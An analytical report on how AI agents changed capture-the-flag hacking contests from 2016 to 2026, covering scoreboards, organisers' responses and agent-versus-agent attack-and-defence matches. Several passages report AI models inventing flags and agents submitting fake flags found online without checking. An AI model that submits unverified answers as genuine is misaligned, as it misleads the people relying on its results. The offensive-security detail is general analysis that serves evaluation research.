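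In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits at a larger event, the 2025 LLM contest at CSAW, a student-run security competition. Participants let the model lead the work in 29 of 48 conversations, which averaged fewer than two exchanges, compared with about ten in the seven conversations where person and model reasoned together. An AI model assigned these labels, and human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 they checked.

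Teams at CSAW had ten days for 16 challenges and could choose how to use AI. The 17 teams that used AI through chat solved 2.7 challenges on average, the two that ran autonomous agents solved 5.5, and the three that combined both methods solved 7.7. The last two groups are too small for a reliable comparison. The best chat team solved eight challenges, and the best team that combined both methods solved nine. As at NeuroGrid, teams able to build an agent were probably already more skilled. The averages also leave out the 16 of 38 teams that submitted no valid solution.

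It is also unclear how new the CSAW challenges were. The organisers drew them from CSAW's own datasets and banned the use of public solutions, which suggests that some solutions were already public or might become public during the ten days. They required chat logs or agent records with every flag and rejected six submissions in 2025. One rejected script did the right calculations for a cryptography challenge and then printed a flag that someone had typed into it. In another rejected submission, a team had told its supposedly autonomous agent which two flaws to exploit and how. Both flags were correct, so an ordinary scoreboard would have accepted them.

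## Open contests in 2026 and the loss of the human baseline

Unlike CSAW, most open contests don't ask teams to show how they found a flag. This became important in early 2026, when so many teams used agents that a contest's results no longer represented human performance. In March 2026, a system that ran several AI models at once won the 688-team BSidesSF contest, and 15 other teams finished with the same score.

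### BSidesSF, March 2026

The BSidesSF 2026 contest accompanied a security conference in San Francisco and ran for 48 hours from 20 March. Teams could be any size, and each challenge was worth fewer points as more teams solved it. The scoreboard on CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) lists 16 teams with the maximum score of 6,244 points.

First place went to Veria Labs, a company that sells AI agents for finding security flaws. Members of .;,;. (pronounced "smiley"), the top American team on CTFtime in 2024 and 2025, founded it. They built their contest system in a weekend and solved all 52 challenges, according to Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, the description they published with the code. The system works as follows:

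1. A program checks the contest website for new challenges every five seconds.
2. A coordinating model starts a group of solvers on each challenge.
3. By default, a group has five solvers: Claude Opus 4.6 at two levels of effort, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex. Each works in its own container with the usual hacking tools.
4. The coordinator reads the solvers' records, shares useful discoveries among them and gives new guidance to any that are stuck.
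5. The first solver to find the flag wins the race for that challenge.

Running several models on the same challenge at once raises the chance of solving it, as repeated attempts do in pass@k, and also shortens the time to a solution. If five solvers each took 30 minutes on average, with independent, exponentially distributed times, the fastest would average 6 minutes. The gain is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same problems, and running five solvers costs several times as much as running one.

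Speed decided the contest, because the organisers broke ties by time. It also affected the international ranking. CTFtime gave Veria Labs 50 points and the team in 16th place 26.6, although both had solved the same challenges. These points fit the formula 25 × (score ÷ top score + 1 ÷ place).

Veria Labs calls the system autonomous, but operators can send hints to its solvers during a contest, and the company doesn't say whether anyone did. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by a security consultant who played, reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved everything except a few challenges that involved searching public sources. Either Veria Labs' system did better on those challenges or its staff helped.

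The consultant had finished fifth in 2025, playing alone. Almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open that year, but it could solve only the easy challenges, and only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026 every challenge had at least 25 solves, and most were solved within minutes of release. According to the account, the challenges were easy to medium in difficulty and not much easier than before. The top ten teams had automated the whole process, though it is unclear from the account how the consultant knew this about all ten.

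The consultant used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on a $100-a-month plan. They prompted the model only to solve the challenge and keep track of its progress, and occasionally steered it. This setup solved almost every challenge and finished 17th with 6,065 points. The consultant expected to have finished about 75th without AI. The team that finished 75th scored 3,379 points, or 54% of the maximum. One player's estimate is rough evidence, but it suggests how far a strong human without AI could fall in the rankings in a year with no loss of skill.

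The median team scored 500 points, 8% of the maximum, so many entrants either had no capable agent or hardly played. Beating 687 teams was therefore easier than it sounds, because the real competition was among a few dozen teams, many of them running similar models.

### Ties in other contests

picoCTF, the student contest in which Claude had placed 297th in March 2025, changed just as sharply. Its organisers at Carnegie Mellon University have records from six years of contests, and Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, compared them. The 2026 edition had 2,978 teams and lasted ten days.

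| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Share of these teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

All of the top 50 teams solved every challenge in 2026, one of them in less than eight hours. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Across all teams, the share of hard challenges solved rose from 5–7% to more than 18%.

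The platform can't see what software players run, so the organisers considered other explanations. Leaked flags usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came at the start and from the top-ranked teams, which is persuasive evidence against a leak. The organisers also say that the challenges were as hard as before, but they offer no measure of difficulty independent of solve times.

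Their argument against an influx of talent as the explanation is weaker. It relies partly on returning players. Of those who came back in 2022, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those whose second contest was after 2023. But the first figure comes from a single year, in which the organisers had expanded the beginner track, and percentiles can't rise for everyone. Even so, talent alone could hardly have cut the median from 40 minutes to five in one year. In *PicoCTF 2026*, cold (2026), a member of the winning team, says that AI solved all the challenges automatically in a very short time.

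A smaller contest for individuals, run by the security company Fluid Attacks, followed the same pattern. In January, 299 active players had 24 hours for 20 challenges, and two of them went unsolved, according to *CTF Edition 2026-1* (2026). On 4 July, 267 players had only 12 hours for 22 challenges, and the top ten overall all finished with 2,735 points, according to *CTF Edition 2026-2* (2026). Some of the change may come from differences in the challenges' difficulty. By July the company also listed separate "Unrestricted" and "AI-Free" rankings.

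In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, the developer Claw Stack reports that its team of agents ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and finished 20th of 362 teams. It is unknown how many of the 19 teams ahead of it were also running agents.

### Tenzai's top 1%

Two days before BSidesSF began, Tenzai, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, announced that its hacking agent had ranked in the top 1% of six "global hacking competitions". It said the agent had beaten more than 125,000 "human experts". The six platforms were websec.fr, dreamhack.io, websec.co.il, hack.arrrg.de, pwnable.tw and Agent Breaker, a game from the AI security company Lakera in which players attack AI agents.

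Several of these are collections of practice challenges that people can attempt at any time. The binary-exploitation site pwnable.tw has been online since about 2016, and players have posted solutions to many of its challenges on blogs and GitHub. Contamination and solution lookup can therefore raise an agent's score there, as they can on Cybench. Agent Breaker is newer and less exposed to these problems.

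Tenzai's defence is that many of the challenges have "gated writeups", meaning that the platforms restrict access to solutions, so the answers are very unlikely to be in training data. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) attributes a weaker claim to the company, that "a portion" of the challenges had gated writeups. Restricting access on the platform also doesn't stop someone who has solved a challenge from explaining it elsewhere.

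The comparison with 125,000 people is also weak because the ranking on a site that is always open includes people who registered years ago, solved one or two exercises and never returned. The announcement gives no evidence that the 125,000 were experts. It also omits which model the agent used, how many challenges it solved, how many attempts it had and whether it could search the web.

The agent's rank among people doesn't show that the challenges were new to it, because people can also use published solutions to move up an old scoreboard. The agent may well have been strong even so. BSidesSF, by contrast, had new challenges, but many of its competitors were agents.

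### "The CTF scene is dead"

In *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 1 May 2026), an Australian player argued that open online contests had stopped working. He had competed for TheHackersCrew, a team that regularly placed in the top ten of major contests. By his account, GPT-4 could solve many medium challenges from a single prompt, but hard ones still decided contests. Claude Opus 4.5 could then solve almost all medium challenges and some hard ones, and Claude Code made it easy to start one agent per challenge and leave the unsolved ones to people. With GPT-5.5, he says, agents could solve much of what a small organiser could realistically produce.

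He concludes that rankings now measure how well teams coordinate AI agents and how much they can spend on them. He doesn't consider the rankings a good measure of skill with AI either, since the coordinating software is free or easy to generate. He also worries about beginners, who used to see their progress on the scoreboard and now have to use AI to keep up before they have learned the basics.

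The essay relies on experience rather than data, but the BSidesSF contest supports much of its argument. Veria Labs built the winning system in a weekend and gave it away. The evidence on spending is more mixed. One player with a $100 plan came within 3% of the maximum score, so spending does not explain most teams' differences in the number of challenges solved. Spending mattered more among the top teams, where extra agents and faster computers could break a tie.

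One of his examples is doubtful. He writes that some of the best contests, "like Plaid CTF", no longer run, but he cites no announcement from the organisers. Plaid CTF ran in April 2025, when Claude entered and scored nothing, so it could have missed at most one annual edition by the time he wrote. A missed year would not by itself show that the contest had ended or that AI was the cause.

Some players reply that agents still can't solve everything in the hardest finals. He agrees but points out that very few people reach those finals, and that they get there through easier qualifiers, which agents may come to dominate. People also often compare language models to chess engines, arguing that engines strengthened chess rather than killing it. He answers that chess players train with engines but may not use them during a match.

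Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (20 May 2026) argues that contests are becoming benchmarks of people working with AI, and that organisers should record how teams use it, how many wrong flags they submit and what they spend on computing. The company's main example is a late-April contest for British financial firms, in which the two leading teams solved 74 of 76 challenges. The winners were a machine-learning expert and a senior penetration tester who directed several agents.

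Hack The Box, which sells such contests to employers, argues that human judgement still beats automation. Its example, a hard challenge that nobody solved, doesn't fully support this, because the people failed as well as their agents. Pogorelec reported that agents also appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's own contest that May. None of this contradicts the claim that scoreboards have stopped measuring unaided human skill, and Hack The Box doesn't object to that change.

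The security firm OtterSec largely agreed with the essay's diagnosis but offered $100,000 to organisers with ideas for fixing the format. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) blames the scoring. A Jeopardy challenge is either solved or unsolved, so once agents solve nearly everything, only luck and computing budgets separate the leaders. He prefers challenges that compare the quality of solutions. In June 2026 he tried one based on a shooting game. Teams worked out how the game communicated with its server, then wrote bots and cheats to beat each other.

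Debono says the resulting table reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't know how to apply the idea to web, cryptography or binary-exploitation challenges. He also regards graded tasks that reward the shortest or most efficient solution as nearly hopeless, because models are good at making small improvements repeatedly. Better scoring might separate the teams again, but since he expects players to use AI, it would not restore a human baseline.

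### What organisers tried

An organiser who wants a human-only scoreboard has to detect AI use from very little evidence. *There's a lot of discourse on Twitter about people using LLMs*, a thread by the former challenge author lina, explains why this is harder than in programming contests. Judges in those contests can read the submitted code, but everyone who solves a CTF challenge submits the same flag. Even a recording of a player's screen wouldn't show whether the player was getting the key ideas from an AI on a second computer.

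RITSEC, a student club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried anyway. It ran its annual contest from 3 to 5 April 2026, according to CTFtime (2026), and banned the use of language models to solve challenges. Players could ask a model to explain a general concept but could not give it challenge files. The contest's challenges lead described the enforcement on sylvie.fyi (2026):

- Some challenges would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time. A very fast solve prompted a closer look.
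- A rule against holding back flags removed one excuse for submitting several in quick succession.
- Organisers asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Honest players did so with enthusiasm, while others sent polished text that a model had obviously written.
- The most useful evidence was an invented flag, which a model had guessed and a careless player had submitted.

The organisers disqualified slightly more than 100 of about 800 teams. Of the 50 teams ranked highest on CTFtime at the time, 36 had entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded.

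The low number of successful appeals doesn't measure how often the organisers wrongly accused a team, because they were reviewing their own decisions. They probably missed AI use more often than they made false accusations. They examined only the top 15 to 20 teams during the contest, and roughly the top 50 plus the leading academic teams afterwards. A player who used a model, checked the flag and waited half an hour before submitting it would have been hard to catch. In some teams, most players followed the rules while others used AI and lied to their teammates about it, so a captain's honest statement doesn't guarantee that the result was achieved without AI.

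Two of the banned teams appear to have belonged to AI developers. According to sylvie.fyi, Anthropic staff ran a team called jeanclaude, and a team from the Chinese company Z.ai identified itself when it asked the organisers to lift its ban. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards against a repeat. The author objected only to developers submitting flags and taking places on the scoreboard, not to their testing models on the challenges, which requires neither.

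KalmarCTF took a gentler approach, also described on sylvie.fyi. Teams could declare that they made little use of language models and appear on a separate scoreboard, which carried no prizes and so gave them little reason to lie. Players liked the scheme, but nobody checked the declarations, and "little use" is a vague category for a researcher who needs a comparison group.

LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, banned all generative AI, including code completion. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains that the organisers considered allowing only free models or only chat assistants, but feared that free models would soon be good enough to solve the challenges. They admitted that they could not fully enforce the ban and said they would trust players to follow it, as they already did with the rule against sharing flags.

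The final was in person, which made cheating riskier. At EPFL, 80 players in ten teams had eight hours to work on about 20 challenges, including a video game and one that involved retrieving a plastic duck from a paddling pool with string. EPFL (2026) lists ten different scores, from 1,843 points for the winner to 657. The team .;,;. finished second, 14 points behind the winner.

Squid Proxy Lovers played in both contests. At BSidesSF it was one of 16 teams with the maximum score, while at LakeCTF it came seventh with 56% of the winner's points. This is consistent with AI having hidden differences between teams at BSidesSF, but LakeCTF was also harder, with a selected field and a shorter time limit. Players and organisers praised the ban. The final is useful as a human baseline because people competed in one place under a clear rule, but it covers only 80 exceptional players. Comparing them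 with AI would still require running agents on the same challenges before solutions spread.

Other organisers built AI into the contest. In March 2026, the student competition iCTF introduced what it called agentic challenges. In a notice to teachers, *International Capture the Flag (ICTF) competition*, joe (2026) said entrants would write prompts and build AI security agents instead of writing code. In the high-school division, 16 of the 39 challenges were agentic, according to ACTION AI Institute (2026), the research centre behind the event. Anthropic paid for that division's prizes.

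The published results don't separate the two kinds of challenge, so they can't show whether the new kind distinguished teams better. Undergraduates submitted 2,318 wrong flags and 284 correct ones. Models may have invented some of the wrong ones, as at RITSEC. The winning high-school team, tjcsc, placed second at BSidesSF a week later with the maximum score. The students may be exceptional, or they may have built very good agents, but the scoreboard doesn't show which.

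picoCTF's organisers have put less weight on their ranking. The site became CyLab Security Academy in May 2026, according to a notice from CyLab Security Academy. Kearns and colleagues describe plans for learning paths and badges, classroom contests in which players can see each other work, and challenges that require an explanation as well as an answer. The global scoreboard will stay. AI was not the original reason for this move, since the organisers had begun keeping the challenges open all year in 2020, after seeing how many teachers used them.

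The 2026 contest also produced an odd example of solution lookup in a live event. The challenges were new and had no real solutions online, but some players' agents searched the web anyway. The agents found pages listing fake flags and submitted them without checking. The players contested their disqualification on the grounds that they had not meant to cheat, and asked the organisers to get the pages removed.

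### Why ranks from different years no longer compare

Suppose an agent finishes 51st among 1,000 human teams, in about the top 5%. The next year, 300 of the teams below it run the same agent and get the same score. The 301 tied entries are ranked by speed and take places 51 to 351. The original agent would finish around 200th on average, in about the top 20%, even though it performs as well as it did the year before.

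At BSidesSF in 2025, only one team came close to solving all the challenges, so an agent that solved every one would have finished at or near the top. In 2026 the same result could have put it in 16th place. The agent would have fallen behind other agents, but anyone who compared only the ranks would conclude that it had fallen behind people.

The name jeanclaude also appears on that scoreboard, in 25th place with 5,468 points. If this was the team that RITSEC later banned, an entry run by Anthropic staff finished behind a consultant who was paying $100 a month for Claude. That result would be some evidence about their setups and how much attention each gave the contest, but almost none about how Claude compares with a human hacker.

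It is difficult to pick an earlier year as the last clean baseline, because almost half the players in the room at BSidesSF were using ChatGPT in 2025, and human performance was changing even before chatbots became common. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) measures how long the first player took to gain full control of each of 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between March 2017 and October 2025. That time fell by about 16% a year, which would reduce it to roughly a quarter over the period. The fall was steepest after language models appeared, but more players, better tools and a growing stock of published solutions could all have contributed. More players alone would tend to lower the fastest time.

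Participation counts alone can't show whether agents caused a change in contest results. Google reports that 4,139 people registered for the 2025 edition of Flare-On, its reverse-engineering contest, and that 2,412 solved at least one stage. Most players dropped out during the first five stages. If more people finish a later edition, the cause could be better agents, easier stages or more experienced players.

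Agents affect points as well as ranks. In contests where a challenge loses points with each solve, its final value used to roughly indicate how hard people found it. If 100 teams run agents that can all solve a difficult cryptography problem, it ends up worth as little as an easy one, even if no unaided player could have solved it. A researcher who later uses those points to judge how hard an agent's solves were will underestimate their difficulty.

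The number of new challenges an agent solves is still informative. Veria Labs' result shows that agents using March 2026 models could solve nearly every challenge in an easy-to-medium contest, most of them probably without help. Measuring how long unaided people would take to solve the same 52 challenges would now require a separate, supervised test.

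## Elite finals and contests where teams attack each other

The hardest CTF finals seem a better place to compare AI with people than open online contests, because only strong teams qualify and they often attack each other instead of solving puzzles separately. An autonomous system first played in such a final in 2016 and came last. Since then, AI has entered elite contests mostly as a tool of human teams, while the newest attack-and-defence tests pit agents only against each other. No published result shows how a current agent, playing alone, would do against the best human teams in this format.

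### Mayhem against people in 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines competed without human operators (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*). Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch its own copies and attack its rivals. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won even though it took too long to receive data and did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, according to fuzyll (2016) in *The Only Winning Move*.

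At the awards ceremony, the organisers of the DEF CON CTF, the best-known contest of its kind, invited the winner, Mayhem, to play in their human final (DARPA, 2016). The final started the same day and ran for about 48 hours. Mayhem, which predates language-model agents, automatically searched each program for inputs that made it fail, then tried to build attacks from them.

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. That was 1,321 behind the team in 14th place and 63% of the winner's 113,555, according to the final scores from the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). The organisers also say Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

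On *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, ForAllSecure's own programme, Vamosi interviews Mayhem's team captain and members of the winning team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). One PPP player had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, and thought it would be very annoying to exploit. While he was still working on it, Mayhem used the same bug against PPP. The attack changed one byte of a stored address, so the program loaded the wrong variables, which gave Mayhem a second way in.

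Mayhem's patches also impressed its opponents. The organisers published every team's patches, so a team could save time by copying a rival's, at the risk that the rival had hidden a back door in it. PPP trusted that Mayhem's patches had no back doors and copied some of them, and saw other teams do the same. Some PPP players had worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge and knew how Mayhem operated, so they may have been well disposed towards it.

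Harder programs and a data error held Mayhem back at DEF CON. PPP's captain remembered about 100 programs in DARPA's contest, mostly easy to medium, and a dozen or fewer at DEF CON, all very hard. DARPA didn't want details of its contest system to leak, so the DEF CON organisers built a separate version that was supposed to behave identically. That version swapped the sender and receiver in the network recordings it gave to teams. Human players noticed and corrected this, but Mayhem could not, so it lost the use of other teams' attacks, which are one of the best sources of ideas in this kind of contest. Mayhem's captain spent a night on a fix, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes.

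Mayhem's last place therefore understates what it could have done with correct data. The rank also doesn't reflect the help Mayhem had. DEF CON's rules let people assist it, and the organisers had redesigned the game to suit it. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, every challenge was a program for DECREE, the simplified operating system from DARPA's contest, instead of the usual mixture, and all teams received the interface that a machine needed.

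Another team combined people with the machine it had entered in DARPA's contest and finished 10th. Mayhem's captain pointed out that such a result doesn't show whether the people or the machine deserved the credit. The same problem applies to every later AI-assisted team.

### The DEF CON final of 2025

DEF CON holds a Jeopardy-style qualifier in spring and a final in August. Claude solved nothing in the April 2025 qualifier. Four months later, an agent helped a human team win one part of the final.

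That final had twelve teams and three kinds of play, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), written by a member of the eighth-placed team. Most of it was attack-and-defence. In "King of the Hill", teams competed to produce the best solution to a task that changed every few hours. The third part, LiveCTF, was a knockout tournament in which one player from each team raced to solve the same puzzle on a live broadcast. The puzzles came from the usual Jeopardy categories, and the organisers designed each to take top players a little under an hour.

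Blue Water won LiveCTF. Its player started an agent at the start of each match and also worked on the puzzle by hand. The agent solved three of the five puzzles on its own. In one match, according to DEF CON's *Call for Hosts*, the player kept working after the agent had submitted the flag, and learned from a judge that the match was over. Blue Water shared few details, but SRLabs' player concluded from the broadcasts that the agent was based on Devin, an AI software engineer, and that about ten copies ran at once. Some players thought this bordered on cheating, but no rule forbade it.

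Three wins against finalists are better evidence of skill than a high rank in an open contest, because every opponent came from one of the twelve best teams. But a race to solve a one-hour puzzle suits software, especially when ten copies of it compete against one person, and nobody was patching the target or attacking the agent. Blue Water came second in the final overall, but its account of LiveCTF doesn't show how much agents contributed to the rest of its score. PPP, which is based at Carnegie Mellon, won for the fourth year in a row (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025).

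### The qualifier and final of 2026

DEF CON chose new organisers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, for 2026. It wrote of the agent that finished before its user noticed, "This year, we expect that novelty to be the norm."

The DEF CON qualifier ran from 22 to 24 May. Its rules allowed AI-assisted work as long as people led it, and teams declared their policy, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). The account is by a joint Brazilian team of about 73 people that declared itself "HumanLedAi", solved 20 challenges and finished 28th of 686. It describes two challenges in enough detail to show what the agents did.

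The first supplied a 20-second radio recording, supposedly from the clickers that students use to answer quizzes. The players worked out how the signal jumped between frequencies and found 68 short tones. An agent then wrongly fitted the tones to a grid of 32 steps, which looked tidy and suggested a five-bit alphabet. The real alphabet had much finer steps, and each tone stood for one character. When the players ran out of ideas, they handed the search to agents, which tried ciphers, timings and groupings without producing readable text. Both the players and the agents failed because they assumed the signal would carry student identities and answers, as a real clicker's would.

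The second challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with the bytes of network packets. Many people typed out the bytes by hand through the night. The strips left out an eight-character code that would log the players in as administrator. Each character had 16 possible values, so there were about 4.3 billion possible codes. A former student realised that the packet's checksum, a short number computed from all its contents, depended on the missing code and could be used to rule out nearly all the possible codes.

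The checksum also depended on a missing date and time, which had to be correct to the second. Two players guessed wrong. A third asked an agent to infer the time from the packets' internal clocks, and its answer left 34,800 possible codes, few enough to try on the server. The organisers' phrase "human-led" roughly describes this solution, in which a person had the decisive idea and an agent supplied a value that people had got wrong.

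This is one team's experience, and 27 teams did better. It doesn't show how the leaders used AI or whether anyone checked the declarations. No public account has been found of which challenges agents solved in the August 2026 final, or of how the finalists used them. This is the largest gap in the record, because that final was the first at DEF CON whose hosts expected agents to be routine.

### Codegate 2026

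South Korea's Codegate final took place in Seoul on 23 and 24 July 2026, after a competition that drew 3,333 participants from 88 countries. An "AI hacker" built by KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum worked on the finalists' problems and placed 18th in the general division, according to the Korean news site Newsway in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The system was the first AI entrant in a Korean final.

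The headline is that AI has not yet surpassed people, but according to the line beneath it, strategies for combining several AI models decided who won. If the winning team was directing AI models, the agent lost to people using AI, and its rank can't show how it would compare with people working without AI. Its 18th place also doesn't show how many problems it solved or how close it came to the teams above it.

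### What an opponent adds to a test

An attack in a Jeopardy-style contest only has to work once, but in attack-and-defence it earns points with each new flag until the target's owner patches the flaw. The owner loses points if the patch also blocks legitimate users. An agent therefore has to notice when its attack stops working and find another way in, while keeping its own services safe and running.

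Teams can also learn from their opponents' attacks and patches. SRLabs' player describes a virtual jukebox challenge from the 2025 final. Its first stage required knowledge of audio modulation, which nobody on the team had, so they recorded a rival's attack and sent it to other teams unchanged. In the second stage, they studied a rival's attack closely enough to write their own. Flags won by resending a recorded attack show that a team monitors its traffic well, but not that it understood the flaw. Good teams disguise their traffic to prevent such copying, and some plant back doors in their published patches to catch anyone who copies those.

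Several researchers want more tests of this kind because undefended ones have become too easy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledges that these tests cost far more and are more complex. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), makes a similar complaint about practice networks that never change. Alias Robotics, which contributed to that paper, argued in 2025 that Jeopardy contests were solved.

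### 466 matches between agents

Machines have competed without people since the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the August 2024 semi-final. The average cost in the final was about $152 a task. The systems did not attack each other.

They do in CyberArena, the largest recent series of attack-and-defence matches between agents. Researchers from 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions ran it, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered it in November 2026 (机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026)). Twelve combinations of model and harness played 466 valid matches, two at a time:

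1. Each side runs its own copy of the same service and can reach only the other side's live copy.
2. A match has three rounds of 20 minutes, during which both agents attack and defend at once.
3. Each round begins with new targets, and flags captured earlier expire. Patches stay in place.
4. Automatic checks test whether the service still does its job, so an agent loses points if it shuts the service down or blocks all traffic.
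5. The score has three equal parts, for rounds in which the agent captured a flag, rounds in which it protected its own, and availability.

| Agent | Harness | Score | Model cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 78.6 | $17.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.8 | $30.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 68.5 | $4.70 |

The other nine scored between 56.3 and 67.1. These scores are not percentages of a test passed. Whenever one agent captures a flag, the other fails to protect one, so the first two parts of the score always add up to the same total across a match. If both services stay up throughout, the average score is 66.7 however skilled the agents are, even if they do nothing. GLM-5.3, in third place, scored barely above that.

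机器之心 presents this as an advantage, correctly noting that a test against opponents can't saturate the way a fixed one does. But the scores only rank these twelve agents, so they can't show whether agents in general have improved. The order is uncertain even at the top. Claude Opus 5 won a slightly larger share of its matches than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.86 against 0.83) and led their direct meetings with three wins, two losses and three draws. A second statistical method also put Opus 5 first, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was not significant.

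The most informative result compares the same challenges with and without a defender. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 each had two attempts at 40 undefended challenges, and all three solved the same 30. In matches against live defenders on those 30, their capture rates by the third round were only 52%, 37% and 35%.

Patches probably explain much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. Each agent also has to defend itself during a match, which leaves less time to attack. In addition, the researchers picked the 30 challenges because all three agents had already solved them. Some of those solves must have been lucky, so even without a defender, a repeat would probably have fallen slightly short of 100%.

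GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for its speed in defence. In the first round its median time to deploy a patch was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the others. In one match against Claude Opus 4.8, it captured a flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2. It then tested the patch with its own attack and fixed a similar flaw nearby. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants, which was arguably the better analysis, but it held all three fixes and deployed them together after 18.9 minutes. It had lost its flag long before then, and it never captured one in return.

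An agent that loses a round must also work out how to avoid losing the next. After a loss, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the next round 44% of the time, while the other agents averaged 62%. In one recorded match, the attacker had installed a plug-in that kept working after the defender fixed the vulnerability used to install it.

CyberArena has live opponents but few new flaws. Of its 40 challenges, 14 derive from past contests, including DEF CON finals, and 26 from publicly known flaws in open-source software. A model's training data may have included descriptions of these flaws, which would help it attack and patch quickly. The models tested are also slightly dated, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, two months before the results appeared in the press.

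### CAI against itself

A year earlier, *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) used the format to test whether AI is better at attack or defence. Alias Robotics' agent CAI played 23 matches of 15 minutes against itself on a Hack The Box service for such duels. Each side used Claude Sonnet 4, with one agent attacking and another defending, and could earn up to 300 points for flags and 200 for availability.

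| What the side achieved | Sides (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence is almost twice as successful as attack only if the services don't have to keep working. More than half of the teams that patched something lost service availability, often because the agent had changed settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote login.

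The researchers attribute 3 of the 11 decisive wins to captured flags, but in two of those three matches each side had captured one flag, and the winner had better service availability. Availability therefore decided ten of the wins, and flags decided one. Another twelve matches were draws, most often with no flags captured and every service running.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defence are near parity once defence includes availability, but their sample is too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from defence leading by 14 percentage points to attack leading by 22. The study also compares patching one flaw with breaking into a machine, which are different achievements, and nobody knew how many flaws each machine contained. People had to redirect the agents at times, so the matches weren't fully autonomous.

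A second test from autumn 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), set CAI with the company's own model, alias1, against Claude Code, Codex and two other coding agents in 20-minute matches. It reports that CAI scored up to 2.6 times as high as its rivals. However, the chart compares CAI's best scores from four pairings with each rival's best from its one pairing with CAI, which would favour CAI even if the agents were equally good.

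### Whether patches hold

The newest evidence is less favourable to defenders. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) used flaws that were not public and let an AI attacker continue after an AI defender had changed the code. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one case, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found a way round it.

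The 117 rounds come from continuing sessions, so they are not separate trials, and one persistent attacker can account for many wins. Bypasses may also explain only some of the wins. After a defender had stopped the original attack, another tested attack worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%). Many defenders may therefore have lost because their patch never stopped the original attack or failed another requirement.

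CyberArena's defenders did much better. In the third round, they kept out even the best attacker about half the time on challenges that attacker could otherwise solve. Attackers had 20 minutes a round and also had to protect their own service. The contrast suggests that a contest's rules, above all how long an attacker can keep trying, affect the balance between attack and defence as much as the models do.

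### Does the format still favour people?

The argument that AI does worse when teams attack each other rests on contests against people. Mayhem came last in 2016, and Claude came seventh of 11 in the American student defence final of April 2026. But Mayhem's technology is a decade old, and Claude's contest tested only defence, against professional attackers who used Claude themselves and had singled it out. Codegate's agent also ranked low, but its contest involved solving problems rather than attacking other teams, and its opponents had AI too.

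Matches among machines suggest that a current agent might perform differently. A first patch within 2.3 minutes is faster than most people could read the code, and an agent can watch every packet without tiring. The matches also show weaknesses that a human team could exploit, such as patches that break the service and repeated losses to the same opponent. Because no people played, the matches don't show whether the strengths or the weaknesses would matter more against a human team.

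A DEF CON final would also reward speed less than a 20-minute round does. Its programs take strong teams hours to understand, and the network closes at night while players keep working on attacks and patches. The SRLabs player describes a team of 30 or more people, with separate tools for recording traffic, launching attacks and submitting flags. An agent would have to find the flaws and also match that level of organisation for two and a half days.

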